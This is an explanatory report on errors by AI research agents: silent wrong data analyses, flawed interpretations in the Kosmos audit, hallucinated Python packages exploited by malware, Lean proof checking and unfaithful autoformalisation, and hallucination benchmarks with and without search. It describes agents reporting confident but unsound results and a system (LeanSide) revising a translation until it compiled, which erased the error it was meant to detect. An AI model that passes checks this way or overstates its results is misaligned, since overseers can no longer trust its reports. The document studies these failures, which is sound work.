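A revision loop responds mainly to crashes and missing output, but many wrong analyses produce neither. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which the data-analysis agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them (70 per cent), the agent returned a normal-looking result with no sign of failure, even though it has its own checking loop.

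Sometimes the script reads the wrong column or the wrong part of one. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes an agent that looked for a book's language in the description column when another column held it. In another case, a script meant to extract the publication year picked up part of the book's ISBN.

An agent can also analyse the wrong population. In an example from *DAComp* (2025), an agent left out two data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so every later calculation used a biased sample.

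A wrong statistical test may be the hardest error to see. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an agent that compared inspection results for drone blades from two suppliers. Its first script crashed after printing p = 0.006. The agent fixed the crash, kept the unsuitable version of the test and reported that the p-value "strongly suggests" one supplier's blades are better. The program that inspected the run confirmed only that the code had finished without an error.

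The wrong analysis can also hide a real effect. One VERITAS hypothesis was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have larger areas that light up on a contrast scan. The difference is one of the clearest in the dataset (p = 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹). In four of five runs, however, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour is. The difference was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.593), and the agents answered that the hypothesis was not supported. Tumours without the mutation are mostly high-grade, and high-grade tumours light up most, so the adjustment removed much of the effect the hypothesis described. An expert who read the saved plan could find the mistake quickly, but the software did not flag it.

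A program can detect some of these errors. Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR that records what the agent has learned about its data and checks each new step against that record. If a script selects rows where the country is "United States", but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step and returns the list. With the same language model, RADAR returned 289 normal-looking wrong results across 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR.

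The improvement was uneven. Among tasks that produced a result, errors in combining or reshaping data fell from 12.4 to 3.7 per cent, but errors in choosing the data fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 per cent. This makes sense because a program can detect that a value doesn't exist but can't determine which of several valid populations the researcher meant.

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that as models improve, they make fewer errors in the scope of the analysis and the choice of variables. However, models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still use unsuitable methods and misread relationships between variables.

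### Right numbers, wrong conclusions

An agent can run an analysis correctly and still fail to draw a sound conclusion from it. *DAComp* also describes an agent that selected the right students from a mental health survey and calculated every required figure correctly, but drew no meaningful conclusion from the results. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) found that some agents chose a final answer that contradicted their own code's output.

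The most useful measurement of this gap comes from an audit of Kosmos, a closed-source commercial research agent. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the agent runs for up to 12 hours, writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It cites a paper or a code notebook for every statement in its reports. Its developers at Edison Scientific asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the cited code or papers.

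| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining results | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The scientists checked each data analysis by trying to reproduce the finding with their own code. When they checked an interpretation, they assumed that the underlying results were correct and judged only whether the conclusion followed. The 57.9 per cent therefore measures only reasoning from results, so an interpretation could pass this test and still be false because the analysis behind it was wrong.

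One rejected interpretation concerned fats in the brains of cooled mice. One type made up 31.0 per cent of a group of membrane fats in these mice, compared with 30.0 per cent in mice kept warm and 30.6 per cent in untreated mice. Kosmos presented the shift as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The evaluator doubted that such a small difference meant anything. Mitchener and colleagues think the system tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific importance.

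The analyses had errors too. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the warm mice, but it had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. The evaluator found only a weak correlation (p of about 0.3).

The sample is small. The percentages correspond to 47 of 55 analyses, 23 of 28 literature claims and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, their true rate could plausibly be between about 36 and 77 per cent. The gap between analysis and interpretation is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The company also chose the reports, which it describes as representative.

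*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) independently tested three other Kosmos hypotheses against thousands of random genes or sets of genes, with mixed results. The first hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system, a defence against cancer, responds to radiation. The data covered only four types of cell, and 76 per cent of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. The second hypothesis named two genes. One of them, CDO1, predicted a response to radiation better than 99.6 per cent of random genes, while the other was unremarkable. The evidence for the third hypothesis was ambiguous. The tests used the same datasets as Kosmos, so even the CDO1 result still needs testing on new data. The comparison with random genes needs few resources, and an agent that can write the original analysis could run it as well.

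### Invented packages

Writing code also introduces a new kind of hallucination. Most scripts rely on packages, which are libraries that other people have written. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, much as they fabricate references.

Spracklen and colleagues measured the baseline in 2025 using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found rates from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.80 per cent, was not much worse than the others. Small models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports 39.2 per cent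 for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters.

As with references, some packages that look fabricated are real. A package's name can differ from the name used to import it; scikit-learn, for example, is imported as `sklearn`. Churilov at first counted many such names as fabrications. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's fabrication rate by about a fifth.

An invented package usually does less harm than an invented paper, because the script can't run without the package. The installer can't find it, so the analysis stops before any result reaches the reader. An agent with a revision loop can then try something else.

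The exception is when someone has registered the invented name. Anyone can publish on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, so an attacker can upload malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. Of 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

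Software can look up each package name in the index before installing anything, but this catches only names that nobody has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names hallucinated by small local models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Churilov counted a package as real if it existed when the model named it, so the reported rates probably miss some of these. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* also checks for suspicious packages that do exist. When it finds a problem, the model tries again, and another model can take over if that fails. The system produced code free of hallucinated packages for 76 per cent of 300 prompts, some of which were designed to induce hallucinations.

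Retrieving documentation before the model writes the script should reduce both invented package names and calls to functions that a real package doesn't have. Churilov suggests that retrieval could eliminate invented packages but did not test this. For routine statistics, it is simpler to limit which libraries a script can use. VERITAS supplies a few standard ones, including SciPy, in an isolated environment. If such an environment also blocks new installations, an invented package name can cause an error but can't install malware.

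## Lean: proofs that a program checks

Lean is an open-source programming language in which a person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof, and a program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. If any step is invalid, the program rejects the whole proof. This is stricter than a Python interpreter, which can run the wrong statistical test without an error. In 2026, AI systems used Lean to check proofs of several famous open problems. However, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its readers have in mind.

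### A statement, a proof and a kernel

Take a very small theorem: if b is no larger than a, then subtracting b from a and adding it back gives a. In Lean, this is

```
theorem subtract_then_add (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : (a - b) + b = a := by
  exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h
```

The first line is the statement. It declares that a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), gives the name h to the assumption that b ≤ a, and ends with the claim. The second line is the proof. It cites a *lemma*, a result that someone has already proved, and supplies h because the lemma requires b ≤ a.

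This lemma comes with Lean itself. Many others come from Mathlib, an open library that mathematicians have built together. It covers topics from school algebra to research-level mathematics, and Lean has checked every proof in it.

Lean expands the short proof into a longer one that spells out each step. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts or rejects the proof. Mistakes by the language model, or in most of Lean outside the kernel, can't make a false theorem pass, because nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it.

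A model can still get Lean to accept a file without proving the theorem. It can write `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and triggers only a warning, or it can declare the result as an axiom, a statement that needs no proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list too. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so people who publish proofs usually report that they used no others.

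### An invented lemma and its repair

Language models invent lemmas much as they invent papers. Suppose a model ends the proof above with `exact sub_add_restore h`. The name looks like one from Mathlib, but the lemma doesn't exist, and Lean replies

```
error: Unknown identifier `sub_add_restore`
```

The model can then use Lean's `exact?` command to search the loaded libraries for a lemma that would finish the proof. Here `exact?` can suggest `exact Nat.sub_add_cancel h`, which the model copies into the file, and the kernel accepts the result.

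Checking a lemma's name in Lean is more reliable than looking up a paper in Crossref, which may have no record of a real paper. Lean has a complete list of everything the proof is allowed to cite, so a proof that cites a name not on the list always fails. The lemma may still exist under another name or in a file that the proof didn't load, but then a search can find it.

Lean also catches the equivalent of an unsupported claim. If the hypothesis `h` were a ≤ b, the lemma `Nat.sub_add_cancel` would still exist but would not apply. Lean would report a mismatch between the condition the lemma needs and the one the model supplied. For a citation in ordinary prose, a person or another language model has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

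### Finding the right lemma

Models rarely get a long proof right the first time. Usually, the model proposes a proof, Lean returns the errors and whatever remains to be proved, and the model revises and tries again. Developers can repeat this for as long as they have the computing time, since failed attempts don't end up in the finished proof.

Mathlib is far too large to fit in a prompt, so many systems retrieve lemmas first. *LeanDojo* (2023) was an early test of whether this helps. Its prover, ReProver, searched for relevant lemmas before writing each step. It proved 51.2 per cent of a random set of test theorems, compared with 47.6 per cent for the same kind of model without retrieval. On a harder set, where every proof used at least one lemma that no training proof had used, it proved 26.3 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent without retrieval. The proportional improvement was larger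 on the harder set.

Later systems search in several rounds. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) describes one that sketches a proof, looks for lemmas to support each step, discards the poor matches and revises the sketch until the lemmas fit together. Its better retrieval led to more completed proofs when the rest of the prover was held fixed. A strong agent can partly make up for a weak search by rewording its query or proving the missing lemma itself. An agent reviewing medical papers can't make up for a missed trial by running the trial itself.

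Poor search can also do harm. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) reports a test on difficult algebra problems, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5. Every version had the same budget.

| Extra search tool | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Lean Finder | 30.7% |
| Lean Finder V2 | 39.3% |

Even without an extra tool, the agent could recall much of Mathlib and search the library's files for particular words. A tool that searches by meaning therefore helps only if its results are worth the time the agent spends reading them, and the older Lean Finder's apparently weren't. Scores varied by only about one point between runs, so the differences are probably real on these problems, although the team that built the winning tool also ran the test.

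### What models proved in 2026

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved on paper in the 1990s. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, but it relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics, and Lean requires proofs of all of it.

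Other results were new. On 18 October, a model at OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, says that although waves can focus very strongly for an instant, they are much more spread out at a typical moment. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

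OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced this result together with a Lean-checked refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The company calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Mathematicians can know from a checked proof that a theorem is true long before anyone can explain why. For the third result, in physics, OpenAI relied on expert review instead of Lean.

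On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for moving the points of a space. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every such operator has at least one line through the origin whose points all stay on that line. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which physicists use in quantum mechanics. An internal Claude model proved that it doesn't by constructing an operator that keeps no smaller nonzero closed subspace in place.

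*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces part of the idea behind Claude's proof to an October result from OpenAI. Claude read that construction on 5 November and had its own proof by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing. The Lean version uses only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted its main theorems.

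External checkers matter because Lean can have bugs, and a bogus proof that exploits a fault in one checker will probably fail in another that different people wrote. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the company shows a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and Anthropic used a later version for the invariant subspace proof. Anthropic also ran its proof of Fermat's theorem through two independent checkers.

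A company can publish mathematical claims that Lean hasn't checked. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that only 42 per cent of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any four-dimensional shape with the topology of a sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, a finer property than topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims in its papers that there are infinitely many, which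 the Lean proof doesn't cover.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a mistake in the translation produces no error message. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the result of such a mistake as a theorem that is "true and off target".

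Subtraction is a good example. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 when both numbers are natural. Now suppose that a textbook says "(a − b) + b = a" and a model translates it like this, without the assumption that b ≤ a:

```
theorem subtract_then_add (a b : ℕ) : (a - b) + b = a
```

With a = 2 and b = 5, the left side is 0 + 5 = 5, not 2. The formal statement is false, so every attempt to prove it will fail. If the textbook was about integers, the right repair is to replace ℕ with ℤ, Lean's symbol for the integers. But a model could also stop the errors by adding the assumption b ≤ a. Lean would then accept the proof, but the theorem would cover only some of the cases in the textbook.

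In that example, the failed proof at least gives a warning. The same definition of subtraction can also make a false claim provable. Suppose someone records reaction times as natural numbers of milliseconds and translates "caffeine never slows anyone down" as

```
theorem never_slower (without_caffeine with_caffeine : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ without_caffeine - with_caffeine
```

Lean accepts a one-line proof of this claim whatever the times are, so the proof is valid but gives no evidence about caffeine's effect. For example, if a volunteer took 310 milliseconds without caffeine and 340 with it, Lean would calculate the difference as 0, which satisfies the claim.

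Translating the words too literally can also be a mistake. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no values and so no maximum. Mathematicians leave out "nonempty" because they know what they mean, but a faithful Lean version has to include it because the statement is false without it. The kernel would never accept a complete proof of the false version, but a model could still build on it if someone had left its proof as `sorry`.

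Definitions can hide mistakes too. A leaderboard on Lean's website includes the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture as a challenge for AI systems. The formal statement is a single line saying that if K is a Kakeya set, its dimension is 3. Its meaning depends on the definition of a Kakeya set, which is in another part of the code. If that definition accidentally described something impossible, the theorem would be true and easy to prove because no set would meet the definition.

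### How often translations go wrong

*Autoformalisation* is the automatic translation of mathematics into a formal language. Developers often report how many translated statements compile, meaning that Lean can read them and their parts fit together. A statement that compiles can still be false or have the wrong meaning.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measures, for eight systems, the gap between the share of statements that compile and the share that also pass a check of their meaning. For the paper's own agent, 87.2 per cent compiled, but only 57.7 per cent passed both tests. Across the eight systems, the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

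A language model did most of the judging, and some of the statements it rejected were correct. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 of the agent's 29.5 points to real translation errors, so about 27 per cent of the statements that compiled were wrong. For two newer models, a similar review found real translation errors in only 4 of the 54 statements that the judge, GPT-5.2, had rejected. Translation seems to be improving, and using an old judge can understate a newer model's accuracy.

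In the same experiment, Lean's error messages improved compilation and accuracy of meaning more than any other tool the agent had. But nearly half of the extra statements that compiled failed the check of meaning. When the agent could also search the library, the gap between the compilation and meaning scores narrowed.

*LeanSide* (2026) shows how revising a translation in response to error messages can make it less faithful to its source. The system translates students' proofs into Lean to check them for errors. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, so a faithful translation wouldn't compile. The system kept revising the translation until it compiled, which removed the mistake it was meant to find, even though it was instructed to preserve the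 student's meaning.

Error rates also depend on the kind of mathematics. In the pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, translation changed the meaning of 19 per cent of statements from graduate-level analysis. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier tests of whether translation preserves meaning mostly used competition or undergraduate problems and didn't cover definitions. Those tests may therefore underestimate error rates in research mathematics, which often introduces new definitions.

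### Checking the statement

The simplest safeguard is for a mathematician to read the formal statement and every definition behind it. This takes far less work than reading the proof. For ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs, *noze* counts twelve statements to read in place of 249 pages. A newcomer to Lean could check the statement of Fermat's theorem in a few minutes, because it needs only whole numbers and powers, but checking the statement of local smoothing requires a specialist who can also read the definitions from analysis.

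Software can translate the formal statement back into English so that a person or a model can compare it with the original. This can miss errors, because a model may silently restore what the first translation left out. *FormalRx* (2026) warns of this problem and sorts translation errors into 28 kinds, so that a checker can identify what is wrong and where instead of just rejecting the statement.

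Another method also translates the English back into formal language, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, according to a separate language-based measure. The test helps find suspicious translations, but it misses a misunderstanding that the model repeats in both formal versions.

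For the invariant subspace proof, Anthropic acknowledges that no program confirms the Lean statement matches the paper, and it published a list of the differences. For example, the paper and the Lean version use different kinds of limit to construct the operator.

The website Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the proof separately, and three checkers accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The audit also expanded every term in the statement to confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a similar-looking statement about Banach spaces would have proved nothing new.

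The audit included a test that other projects could copy. The theorem is true only for closed subspaces, so the auditors deleted that condition and ran the proof again. Lean rejected it. If the altered version had passed, something would have been wrong with the definitions or with Lean itself.

When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

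### Why most research has no such checker

Everything in a proof has to follow from its axioms and definitions. A program's behaviour similarly follows from its instructions, so Lean is also suitable for some questions about software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

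The caffeine study begins with measurements instead. Lean could confirm that a fall from 310 to 279 milliseconds is 10 per cent, and that a formula gives the right p-value if the volunteers' differences are independent and normally distributed. It can't check whether the differences meet those conditions, whether the timer worked or whether the volunteers stayed awake all night. Someone would have to enter these as assumptions, and the kernel would accept false assumptions as readily as true ones.

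Even with perfect data, the conclusion would not follow with certainty. Results from six volunteers can support a claim about sleepless people in general, but results from sixty more might overturn it, whereas new data can't overturn a proved theorem. Many scientific terms are also hard to define precisely enough for Lean. Researchers can disagree about how little sleep counts as sleep deprivation, and a formal definition would only specify which threshold the theorem used.

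## The same models with and without tools

Lean can check a whole proof, but for most research questions the only way to learn how much a tool helps is to measure it. The cleanest test is to ask one model the same questions with and without the tool. Researchers have run such tests of web search and code interpreters on many models, including several from late 2026. Search removed most faulty references but removed far fewer unsupported claims, and the strongest models gained little from tools on questions about experimental images.

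### Accuracy and hallucination rate

A model can answer more questions correctly and still guess at all the others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* therefore scores the two separately. The company, which compares AI models independently of their developers, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and the models answer from memory. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The second measure is

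hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. Of the questions a model failed to get right, the rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

This makes the rate hard to use for judging tools. Suppose a model working from memory gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its hallucination rate is 200/400, or 50 per cent. With web search it gets 900 right, gets 80 wrong and declines 20, so the rate is 80/100, or 80 per cent. The hallucination rate has gone up even though the model gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. A fair comparison also needs wrong answers as a share of all questions.

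In the results from autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with 54 against 46 for Fable 5.1. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable 5.1 answered 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 per cent then implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore have given more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

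Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but a model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the earlier version of the test. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer.

Developers can also change how much a model guesses without changing much of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

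Models without tools have improved quickly on this test. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net score was 4.8. A year later the best score was 54, on a version that had dropped the questions most models could already answer. A tool's measured benefit therefore depends on when it was measured, because newer models make fewer errors for it to prevent.

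### Web search on and off

GPT-5 with search correctly answered 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA, a popular set of short factual questions, about 3 per cent of which are faulty. We can learn little more about search from such questions, so *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

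The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program built on GPT-5-mini broke a sample of the answers into single claims and opened the cited sources, including PDFs. It checked whether each source existed and supported its claim. For programming, it flagged any answer that named a nonexistent package or function. The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims, or of programming answers, that failed. It differs from Artificial Analysis's rate of the same name.

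| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on law and for Opus 4.5 on programming. With at most 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming answers per model, both increases are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that search had no measurable effect in those two cases.

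For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting those failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a correct reference that does not support them.

| Share of claims about research papers | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Both sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
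| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the faulty references for both models. But nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a sound reference that didn't support them, about the same share as without search. The proportion of its sound references that had this fault fell from 66 to 49 per cent because it cited more real papers. Someone who checked only whether the papers existed would have concluded that search had nearly solved the problem.

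Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they often had to describe a paper they had not read. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedia pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. This difference probably explains some of Opus 4.5's lead, but a researcher who wants the original paper may not consider citing encyclopaedias an advantage.

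The judge is fairly reliable. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9 per cent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time. Errors on that scale could not produce a 50-point gap, but they are another reason to ignore a two-point gap.

In a long conversation, a model can repeat its earlier mistakes, and a later search may not fix this. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model's input for each new question includes its earlier answers. A researcher who notices an invented paper may do better to start a new conversation.

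### Questions from a study of legal research tools

Most of the legal questions in HalluHard come from *Hallucination-free?*, a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues assessed commercial AI tools for legal research. On a sample of these and similar questions, about a third of the claims from each general model failed the check even with search on. This result does not show how well the commercial products perform, since they may search curated collections of cases and statutes instead of the open web.

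One of the questions asks whether a court can admit a witness's testimony in the trial of a mechanic accused of assaulting a nurse. The witness would testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away. A search can find the hearsay rule and its exceptions, but the model still has to work out which exception applies.

GPT-5.2's other results on the legal questions fit this explanation. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4 per cent with reasoning switched off, 28.8 per cent at low reasoning effort, 33.5 per cent at medium and 25.7 per cent at high. Switching on reasoning at any level changed the rate more than adding search did. The rate did not fall steadily as reasoning effort increased, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

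### Eleven models with search and code

The models in HalluHard are now several generations old. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE) repeats the comparison with newer ones. It has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of which require reading an image such as a spectrum, a gel or a micrograph. Ten models could use web search and a code interpreter, and Gemini 4 Argon could use only search. No model had to use its tools.

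The last two columns below count the answers that changed because of a tool. A language model proposed a cause for each changed answer, and experts in the field then reviewed the records and corrected the proposal where necessary.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Corrected by a tool | Made wrong by a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 45.5% | 122 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | 103 | 19 |
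| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.8% | 47.8% | 84 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.9% | 40.8% | 81 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | 75 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | 101 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 24 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | 48 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 56.1% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | 42 | 20 |

All eleven models scored higher with tools, but GPT-6 Astra improved by only one question. The three models that were best without tools gained the least. Gemini 4 Argon gained just 1.2 points, and the search tool probably did not cause that gain, since it accounted for only five of the model's 103 changed answers.

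Models do not give the same answer every time, so some answers change between runs regardless of tools. Across all eleven models, 1,150 answers went from wrong to right and 681 from right to wrong. The reviewers traced 708 of the improvements and 250 of the losses to tools. The remaining 442 improvements and 431 losses are close to the even split expected from chance, which is good evidence that the reviewers separated tool effects from chance fairly well overall.

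The split between improvements and losses is less even for individual models. Of GPT-6 Astra's changes not traced to a tool, 11 were improvements and 32 were losses. Tools may hurt performance in ways the records don't show, like the extra burden that may explain ChemToolAgent's losses on general chemistry questions. But Claude Opus 5 had the opposite imbalance, with 56 improvements and 30 losses. The runs with and without tools sometimes used different interfaces, which could have raised or lowered scores. A difference of a point or two in the table is too small to attribute to tools.

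### How a correct answer becomes a wrong one

Of the corrections made with tools, 48 per cent came from retrieving a fact and 37 per cent from using code to enlarge, measure or otherwise analyse the image. Most of the rest came from searching for confirmation, and only 4 per cent came from calculation.

The losses mostly came from how the models used the results. Suppose a model is shown a gel in which a protein disappears after a treatment, and is asked what the treatment does. Without tools, it reads the gel and answers correctly. With search, it reads the gel the same way, but then finds several papers in which similar treatments increase the protein, and changes its answer to match them. The papers may be right, but they describe different experiments from the one in the question.

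In nearly half of the losses that the team could classify, 118 of 247, the model gave too much weight to what it had retrieved, or the retrieved material was itself misleading. In 62 cases the model chose the wrong action, such as an unsuitable way of processing the image. In 41 it misread a result or made a mistake in its code, and in 26 it kept calling tools and lost track of the question or never gave a final answer. Over-reliance on search results accounted for 23 of Qwen3.8 Flash's 42 losses.

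A developer could have the model write down what the image shows before it searches, so that any later change to that description is visible. SEE did not test this, but it would make the most common kind of loss much easier to catch.

### Relevant passages that do not contain the answer

A search can also mislead a model when it returns passages on the right subject that lack the fact needed to answer the question. For the question about caffeine after a sleepless night, a passage about well-rested volunteers could supply a precise figure, and a model that would otherwise have declined to answer might use it.

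Fan and colleagues found something similar when models answered from memory. They asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models usually declined to answer about invented works but tended to guess about obscure ones. The team suggests that obscure works appear just often enough in the training text to prompt a guess. A relevant but incomplete retrieved passage may have the same effect, although the experiment did not test retrieval.

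SEE tests the effect of missing evidence more directly. It removed the images from all 1,116 questions and gave 28 models only the text, without tools. The text still described the experiment but usually did not contain enough information to answer the question. Average accuracy fell from 35.5 to 21.0 per cent. The models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 9.2 per cent of the 31,248 responses.

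Some of the other responses were not hallucinations. The instructions asked for an answer, some questions contained useful clues, and the 9.2 per cent excludes responses that mentioned the missing image but still guessed. Even so, roughly 70 per cent of the responses neither gave the correct answer nor declined to answer because the image was missing.

Some newer models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol detected that the image was missing and declined to answer on 15 per cent of the questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience also fell between these two models. But Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest rate of any model on the current version of AA-Omniscience, declined on fewer than 2 per cent of the questions with missing images. A model that declines questions it cannot answer from memory may still answer when its evidence is incomplete,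 so developers need to test both situations.

Rules about when a model should decline to answer can prevent many of these errors, as they did when MuninAI required an exact supporting sentence. The model then refuses instead of giving a wrong answer, but the user still has to find the missing fact.

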